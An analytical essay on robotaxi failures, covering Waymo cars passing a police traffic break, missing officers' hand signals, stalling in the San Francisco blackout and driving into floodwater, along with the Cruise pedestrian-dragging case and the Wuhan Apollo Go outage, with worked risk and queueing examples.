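On 6 November, California Highway Patrol officers used a traffic break to slow traffic while they cleared debris from the northbound side of Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in this manoeuvre, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic ahead of them, where people can work on the road.

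A single car that gets past the patrol car can reach the officers while they are still clearing the road. Suppose the debris lies 3 kilometres ahead, ordinary traffic drives at 90 km/h and the patrol car holds everyone behind it to 45 km/h. The last vehicle ahead of the patrol car passes the debris after two minutes and the patrol car arrives after four, so officers on foot have two minutes to clear the road. A taxi that slips past the patrol car after one minute and returns to 90 km/h will reach the debris after two and a half minutes. By then the officers have been working for only 30 seconds, and they believe that the road is empty.

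Passengers in another vehicle filmed a driverless Waymo car trying to get past the Highway Patrol's traffic break. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that several officers used their vehicles to block the car, after which it stayed back with the other traffic. Rivers adds that it briefly drove on the shoulder. The Highway Patrol said that the car "ultimately complied", but because it was blocked, its staying back doesn't show that its software recognised an order.

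No public account explains why the car tried to pass. When Police1 reported the incident, the Highway Patrol had not spoken to Waymo about it, Waymo had not answered NBC Bay Area's questions, and it was unclear whether anyone was on board.

The simplest explanation is that the planner treated the patrol car as a slow vehicle and tried to overtake it. In that case, it would have treated the weaving as erratic driving, and the empty road ahead would have favoured overtaking. The software may instead have recognised an emergency vehicle and tried to get out of its way. Flashing lights on a police car behind usually mean that a driver should move aside, but in a traffic break they mean that nobody may pass. Waymo's cars had made a similar mistake with school buses, passing them when they should have waited. The brief move onto the shoulder fits either explanation.

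Waymo could probably settle the question from the car's records. If the software classified the patrol car as ordinary traffic, engineers would first need to fix how it recognises police vehicles. If it recognised a police vehicle and predicted that the Waymo car was impeding it, they would need to change how the Waymo car responds. The June improvement for emergency vehicles may not have applied, because nothing in the reports suggests that the patrol had marked a construction zone.

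### California's order

On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all of the state's freeways, for both testing and passenger service. It announced the order the following Tuesday. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones containing workers, vehicles and equipment. The department cited the three cars on US Route 101 near Burlingame and the traffic break. It noted that these incidents followed an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo had made after May.

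The order stays in force until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, and will then review whether freeway driving can resume. Handling every construction zone correctly would presumably not satisfy the department if a car tried to pass another traffic break.

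Waymo said it was working with the DMV, had temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets, and would continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. It stressed that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, and that its service on ordinary streets provides more than half a million trips a week. Neither point really addresses the DMV's finding, which concerned the danger to people working on freeways.

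The published condition sets no pass mark. The mileage formula requires about 300 faultless encounters to show a failure rate below 1 per cent. Waymo could collect them with a specialist at the wheel, provided that it counted every necessary intervention as a failure. But 1 per cent may be far too high, because at that rate a fleet that met 100 closures a night would still send a car into an average of one a night.

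### The officer behind the traffic

Waymo filed another recall, 26E087, on 19 November, about junctions where people direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer until something temporarily hid the officer from view.

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives more detail from the filing. On 8 May 2026, officers directing traffic at an intersection signalled the car to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The details of the obstruction depend on AutoSpies' second-hand account, but the outline agrees with what Waymo said publicly.

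In the example of the officer and the green light, the car had to recognise the officer's signal and rank it above the light. Here the car did both, but it failed because it stopped following the instruction once the officer was out of sight.

A police officer's order changes what a driver may do until someone withdraws it, even if the driver loses sight of the officer's signal. The officer can't keep an arm raised in view of every driver, because he has to turn towards other traffic and lorries pass between him and the drivers he has stopped. An officer in the middle of a junction can also see vehicles that waiting drivers can't. If drivers could move off as soon as the junction looked clear to them, he couldn't protect anyone from those hidden vehicles.

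A rule that looks only at the present moment would be

G( officer_signals_stop → behind_line ),

with G for "always". When a lorry hides the officer, the car's software no longer detects a stop signal, so the rule permits the car to go. A better version uses U, for "until":

G( officer_signals_stop → ( behind_line U released ) ).

The car must now stay behind the line from the moment it detects the signal until someone releases it. (Strictly, U also requires the release to come eventually. Engineers would use a weaker "until" that lets the car wait as long as necessary.)

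To apply this rule, the planner has to store the order, the lanes it covers, where the car must wait, and who gave the order. It also needs criteria for what releases the car, such as a wave from the same officer or from a colleague who has taken over. An empty junction would not be enough. *TrafficSignBench* gave a planner a similar memory for speed limits, but a speed sign's place and meaning are fixed, whereas an officer can change the instruction with one movement while the car's view is blocked.

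The planner must also distinguish an officer who is hidden from one who has left. If the cameras have a clear view of where he stood and he isn't there, he may have finished directing traffic. But his absence from the image doesn't show whether he has left if a lorry is blocking that view.

A planner can express this as a probability. Suppose that stop orders at a junction last 40 seconds on average and are equally likely to end in any second. If the car loses sight of the officer for t seconds and learns nothing else, the probability that the order still holds is

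p = e^(−t/40).

After 3 seconds this is 93 per cent, and after a minute it is 22 per cent. If the ratio of harms is a hundred to one, as in the green-light example, the car should wait until p falls to about 1 per cent, which takes roughly three minutes. The view would usually clear long before then.

The car usually has other evidence too. On 8 May, cross traffic hid the officer. If he was waving that traffic through, its movement was a good reason to think his order to the Waymo car still applied. A planner that treated those vehicles only as objects blocking its cameras would have missed this evidence.

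Remembering an officer's stop signal indefinitely would cause a different problem. Officers sometimes leave without waving on every car, so a taxi that waited to be waved on could block the junction after they had gone. It could ask remote assistance, but if a lorry blocks the cameras' view, the person helping can't see past it either. A better sign that the order has ended would be that the officers have left and the traffic lights are controlling other vehicles again.

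Hogan also points out that someone who isn't a police officer might wave a car through a red light, and that an officer might send a robotaxi towards a freeway it isn't allowed to use. A car needs stronger evidence to obey an order to go than an order to stop, because obeying a bystander's mistaken "go" could cause a crash, while obeying a mistaken "stop" usually causes only a short delay. With the same ratio of harms, the car should enter on a red light only if it is more than 99 per cent sure that the order is genuine and meant for it. If an officer diverts traffic onto a California freeway, the order conflicts with the DMV's restriction, and the car's best option may be to stop somewhere safe and ask for help.

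Waymo began installing an update for hand signals in mid-September, according to AutoSpies, and completed it on 6 November, six months after the collision. The company hasn't published a test of whether its cars now keep following an officer's order when they can no longer see the officer. Such a test would be easy to run on a track by driving a van between the car and a person in uniform.

### A weak repair or a wider problem

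By June, Waymo had used temporary measures that failed to prevent further incidents. Koopman argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that these failures called into question how the company validates such measures. He also asked whether the difficulty might be a drawback of moving to end-to-end machine learning. A learned system can improve on the examples used to correct it and still fail when the cones are arranged differently. But Waymo hasn't published enough about the June software to show which components it changed, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

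The best defence of Waymo is that closures vary widely and each repair worked for the situations it was designed for. The April measures dealt with closed ramps, and the cars then failed at cones. The traffic break involved neither ramps nor cones, and on 8 May the car had correctly recognised the officer's order. On this view, the company is finding out how many ways people can override the usual rules.

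That seems right about the traffic break and the hidden officer, but it doesn't fit the three cars on 9 November well. The June software was supposed to recognize freeway construction zones better and give them more priority over other hazards. A freeway lane coned off for construction is the central example of such a zone, so driving into one is evidence that the repair was too weak even for its intended purpose.

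A later software release may also have undone a repair that once worked. Waymo's published count shows no incidents from the return to freeways on 25 June to the end of September, then 11 in 40 days. The August 2025 release had similarly caused a new fault at school buses. But the recall's count starts on 1 October, possibly because Waymo reviewed only incidents from that date. Waymo also expanded freeway service to Austin in September, so its cars may simply have met more closures.

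As with the school buses, engineers could separate these explanations by replaying the recorded May and autumn incidents on both the June and October software. If the June software still drives into the May closures, the repair was weak from the start. If the June software stays out of them but the October software drives in, a later change undid the repair. If both versions stay out of the May closures but enter the autumn ones, the repair was too narrow. Regulators could ask Waymo for these results before allowing its cars back on freeways.

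A broader fix would make the car cautious whenever there is evidence that someone has taken control of the road, even if the scene fits no known category. Hogan recalls being confused by his first traffic break in California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car anyway. A planner with a similar default would probably have prevented the incident on Interstate 280. The default would have to depend on the signals of whoever is in charge rather than on what other drivers do, since four human drivers passed the stop arms of the school bus in Austin before the Waymo car did.

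## Incidents in power cuts, floods and after a crash

Drivers in California must treat a junction as a four-way stop when its traffic lights lose power. Waymo's cars were already designed to follow this rule when a substation fire blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But they also blocked streets, because a car that was unsure about a dark junction waited for a person to confirm that it could go.

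The cars asked for confirmation as a fallback when they were unsure, and in the blackout these requests did more harm than the uncertainty itself. Fallbacks also went wrong when a car encountered deep water in Texas, when another lost track of a pedestrian it had hit, and when a Chinese fleet apparently lost its data link.

### How the blackout overwhelmed Waymo's staff

Waymo (2026) set out the timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees its passenger service. Some signals went dark as early as noon, and the cars handled them for hours without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., the number of confirmation requests to remote assistance (staff who advise a vehicle without steering it) rose far above normal. The cars were designed to wait for a reply, so as replies slowed, some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55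 p.m.

The surge began around sunset, about two hours after the outage peaked. Waymo doesn't mention darkness as a cause, but an unlit signal is presumably harder to see at night.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo had at first withheld the figure as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Some cars stopped several times, but some accounts misreported the number of stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says ordinary congestion and other drivers' erratic behaviour caused some of the stops. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to fetch the remaining cars.

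Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have crossed more than three-quarters of those signals without stopping for long. But a single car stopped in a junction can hold up everyone behind it. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. One of the city's emergency dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

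### Why the queue grew so fast

A fleet can go from normal service to gridlock within an hour, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose ten assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour. On a normal day, each of 800 cars sends one request every two hours, or 400 an hour in total, which keeps only three or four assistants busy. In a blackout, each car sends four requests an hour, or 3,200 in total, and the backlog starts to grow by 2,000 an hour.

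The backlog can't keep growing at that rate, because a car waiting for an answer sends no new requests. It levels off once the cars still driving send only as many requests as the staff can answer. If each driving car sends four requests an hour, this happens when 300 cars are driving and 500 are standing still.

| Time since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
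| 5 minutes | About 140 | 7 minutes |
| 15 minutes | About 320 | 16 minutes |
| 30 minutes | About 430 | 22 minutes |
| 1 hour | About 490 | 25 minutes |

Ten assistants look like plenty as long as the cars run into difficulty independently of each other. The hourly total would then typically vary by about 20 from 400, and chance alone would almost never raise it to 1,200. In a blackout, the difficulties are no longer independent because every car faces the same problem. To keep up, the company would need 27 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on other days.

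Answering the requests in a poor order can make the delays even longer. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may release a car that can't move until the one in front of it does.

Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of about 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one agent for every 43 cars, but outsiders can't tell whether that is enough without knowing how often the cars need help. Senator Markey asked seven companies for this information, and none disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

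### Fewer questions or more staff

Waymo added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so that it can react sooner. Staff can now also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests.

The second change attacks the cause of the queue, since one person's answer about the power supply can serve hundreds of cars. Suppose that on a normal day 1 signal in 10,000 is dark, and that the cameras wrongly report 1 lit signal in 1,000 as dark. When a car detects a dark signal, the probability that it really is dark is

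0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9 per cent,

so asking a person makes sense. In a marked region where 90 per cent of signals have failed, the same calculation gives 99.99 per cent, and the car can go ahead with the four-way-stop rule. This depends on the mark being up to date. If the power comes back and nobody removes the mark, the car will be just as confident about a working red light that it has failed to detect.

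Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving safety, told Fortune that the incident appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, because Waymo couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began having problems.

He seems right about the timing. In the invented example, a company that reacted after five minutes would have had 140 cars to clear instead of nearly 500. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's managers said they carried on because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the electricity company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic. But Waymo could have refused new trips while it finished the ones in progress.

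He is less convincing when he separates management from software. The software determined when a car would request help and where it would wait for a response, and Waymo's fix includes giving the cars better information.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but did not say how many staff it had added. City departments wanted their "avoid the area" notices to feed directly into Waymo's software, but the company would not commit to this. Starting in July, a state law required operators to answer emergency services within 30 seconds.

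A rehearsal would be the better way to find out whether the changes work. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Koopman suggested mock disaster drills at Waymo's test sites with city officials present. Engineers could switch off the signals on a closed course and simulate requests from several hundred other cars. The useful results would be the longest wait and the number of cars left in a traffic lane, since an average could hide a long wait by one car in front of the fire station.

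### Detecting a flood and driving into it

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed, but still drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away, as FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports.

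The perception system had therefore detected that the lane might be impassable, but the planner chose the wrong action. Waymo describes the defect similarly in its filing, stating that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects such a lane. Waymo left the field for the cause blank.

Slowing down is often a good compromise when a planner's estimates are uncertain. On a wet road it shortens the braking distance and makes the tyres less likely to skid. In a flood, most of the danger comes from the depth and the current, so a slow car may be no safer than a fast one. Suppose the planner estimates a 20 per cent chance that the water is impassable, and assigns a penalty of 1,000 points to losing the car and 20 to stopping on a fast road. Driving in then carries an average penalty of 200 points at any speed, so the car should stop. But if the planner treats the water as a wet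 road, where halving the speed removes most of the risk, it may calculate a lower penalty for slowing down than for stopping. This is one possible explanation of the defect, and Waymo could confirm it or rule it out from the car's records.

It is also unclear why the defect affected only faster roads. Stopping there is more dangerous because a driver behind may not expect it, so designers may have given it a higher penalty. A car at 40 mph also needs about 53 metres to stop gently, so it would have to start braking while the water is still some way off and its depth is hard to judge.

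On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads with a raised risk of flooding. All 3,791 recalled vehicles received these limits. The company also suspended service in San Antonio, where another of its cars had recently had trouble with flooding, according to a local news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Waymo recalls robotaxis for flood fixes*.

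These limits narrow the operational design domain but don't change how the planner responds to water. They work if Waymo can predict where floods will occur, which is difficult with a burst water main or a sudden storm. A car that meets deep water on a fast road outside the restricted areas may still slow down and drive into it.

NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) acknowledged Waymo's recall on 11 May. It noted that the final remedy was still under development and required an amended report describing it. Waymo doesn't appear to have announced a final remedy since.

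Cars told to stop for any water could block roads that are safe to cross. In early May, a Waymo car blocked a lane in Austin, apparently because of water on the road, while human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. Their crossing was evidence that the water was shallow. A planner could use such evidence, although people also misjudge floods, and a tall pickup truck can cross water that would stop a car.

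### The pedestrian under the Cruise car

The best-documented case of a harmful fallback happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a woman in the lane next to a driverless Cruise taxi and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), according to Smart Cities Dive, and stopped. It then moved again, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

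Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the events and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes, and published the results in January 2024. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the system failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position. As a result, the car continued driving instead of making an emergency stop.

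The second movement was meant as a safety measure. Koopman (2024), who analysed the published review, explains that the car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that ends a trip when the vehicle can't go on. The software had wrongly inferred a glancing contact with another vehicle, after which pulling out of the traffic lane would have been sensible. But there was a person under the car, so any movement was dangerous.

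His *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) describes the underlying failure as a kind of forgetting. The car lost track of the pedestrian after the other vehicle hit her. When it began to pull over, its software no longer took into account that it had just run over someone, and it failed to detect the dragging even though her legs were partly in view of a camera. Similarly, Waymo's car in the police-controlled junction stopped following the officer's order once traffic hid him. A pedestrian who disappears from the sensors' view at the moment of a collision is probably under the car or right beside it, so losing sight of her was a reason to stay still.

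Exponent and Koopman disagree on whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that the car couldn't have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business. Koopman says there were several possible ways to avoid the first impact, and that the software couldn't recognise that another vehicle was about to hit a pedestrian in the next lane. His view seems more useful to engineers, because a careful driver who noticed a person in front of a moving car one lane away would slow down without having to predict where the impact would throw her.

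They have less reason to disagree about the dragging. Koopman argues that Cruise could have prevented it by requiring a car that has hit a pedestrian to get remote confirmation before moving again. He adds that remote staff seem to have known about the crash almost at once, so the car might not have had to wait long.

This is the same kind of safeguard that blocked streets during the blackout, but it makes far less work for staff after a collision with a pedestrian. Such collisions are rare and normally unconnected, so a fleet would seldom have two cars waiting for confirmation at the same time. A mistaken "go" would also do far more harm with a person under the car than at a junction with dead traffic lights, where the car has already stopped and checked for traffic.

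California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The state said this was partly because the company had not told officials about the dragging when it met them the morning after the crash. General Motors later closed the robotaxi business.

### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

The nearest equivalent in 2026 to the San Francisco blackout happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March. At least 100 driverless taxis from Apollo Go, owned by the technology company Baidu, stopped on busy roads and couldn't move, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. That was up to a tenth of the local fleet, which Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts at more than 1,000.

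The doors opened, but some passengers didn't dare to get out into heavy traffic, and local media reported waits of nearly two hours. Police recorded no injuries. At least three road accidents were linked to the disruption, according to CarExpert's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* (2026).

Police called the cause a "system failure" without explaining it. According to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" strategy of stopping where they were, including on the city's ring roads. Officials hadn't confirmed this explanation. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) also suspected a "safe stop" feature and mentioned faulty algorithms as another possible trigger.

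If the commentary is right, hiring more remote staff wouldn't have helped, because nobody could reach the cars. Some experts first suspected the same problem in San Francisco, where the outage also disrupted mobile networks, but Waymo attributes the stops to its backlog. Preparing for one of these failures may not prepare a company for the other.

A draft of a mandatory Chinese safety standard was completed in June 2026. According to the commentary, it would require an automated driving system to respond reasonably using its onboard software when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, rather than just pass the problem to remote staff. According to San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, China had reportedly stopped issuing new robotaxi licences after the incident, and authorisation was in force again by 23 July.

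Tesla and Zoox also operated in San Francisco during the blackout, but they offer little basis for comparison. Elon Musk said that Tesla's robotaxis were unaffected, but those cars had human drivers on board. It was unclear whether the outage had affected Zoox, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025).

### When stopping is the safe choice

Stopping removes the danger a vehicle creates by moving, but it can leave passengers in fast traffic or block people who need to get past. Stopping is clearly the better choice when the road ahead is flooded or a pedestrian is under the car, but it may do more harm than good on a ring road or at a junction on an ambulance's route.

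Smith argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition should exclude stops that are too hazardous. He adds that a system that simply pauses in a live lane, in a way that a human driver would not, should arguably count as Level 3 instead of Level 4. Under this standard, a company couldn't say that a car standing in a dark junction had reached safety. The standard would need exceptions, because a car may be right to stay in the middle of the road after a collision.

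The balance between the harms of crossing and waiting can change within minutes. If wrongly crossing a dark junction does 100 times as much harm as wrongly waiting, the same ratio as for an officer's stop signal, the car should wait whenever the probability that crossing is wrong exceeds about 1 per cent. If an ambulance is stuck behind the car, waiting might do 50 times as much harm as before, and the car should wait only if that probability exceeds one-third. The car can detect an ambulance directly behind it, but it relies on the company's control centre for information about one three streets away or about the several hundred other Waymo cars in the same position.

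A sensible fallback would therefore have a time limit. A car that gets no answer within a minute could creep to the kerb or leave the junction if its sensors show a clear path. But after any contact with a person, or if a pedestrian has disappeared close to the car, it should stay where it is until someone has checked.

An earthquake would test this arrangement much harder than a blackout. Koopman called the San Francisco outage a "shot across the bow" and told Insurance Journal, in *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Traffic signals would fail, roads could crack or flood, and mobile networks might go down just after dozens of cars had hit something. A person would need to confirm that nobody was under each of those cars, but staff might have no way to reach the cars.
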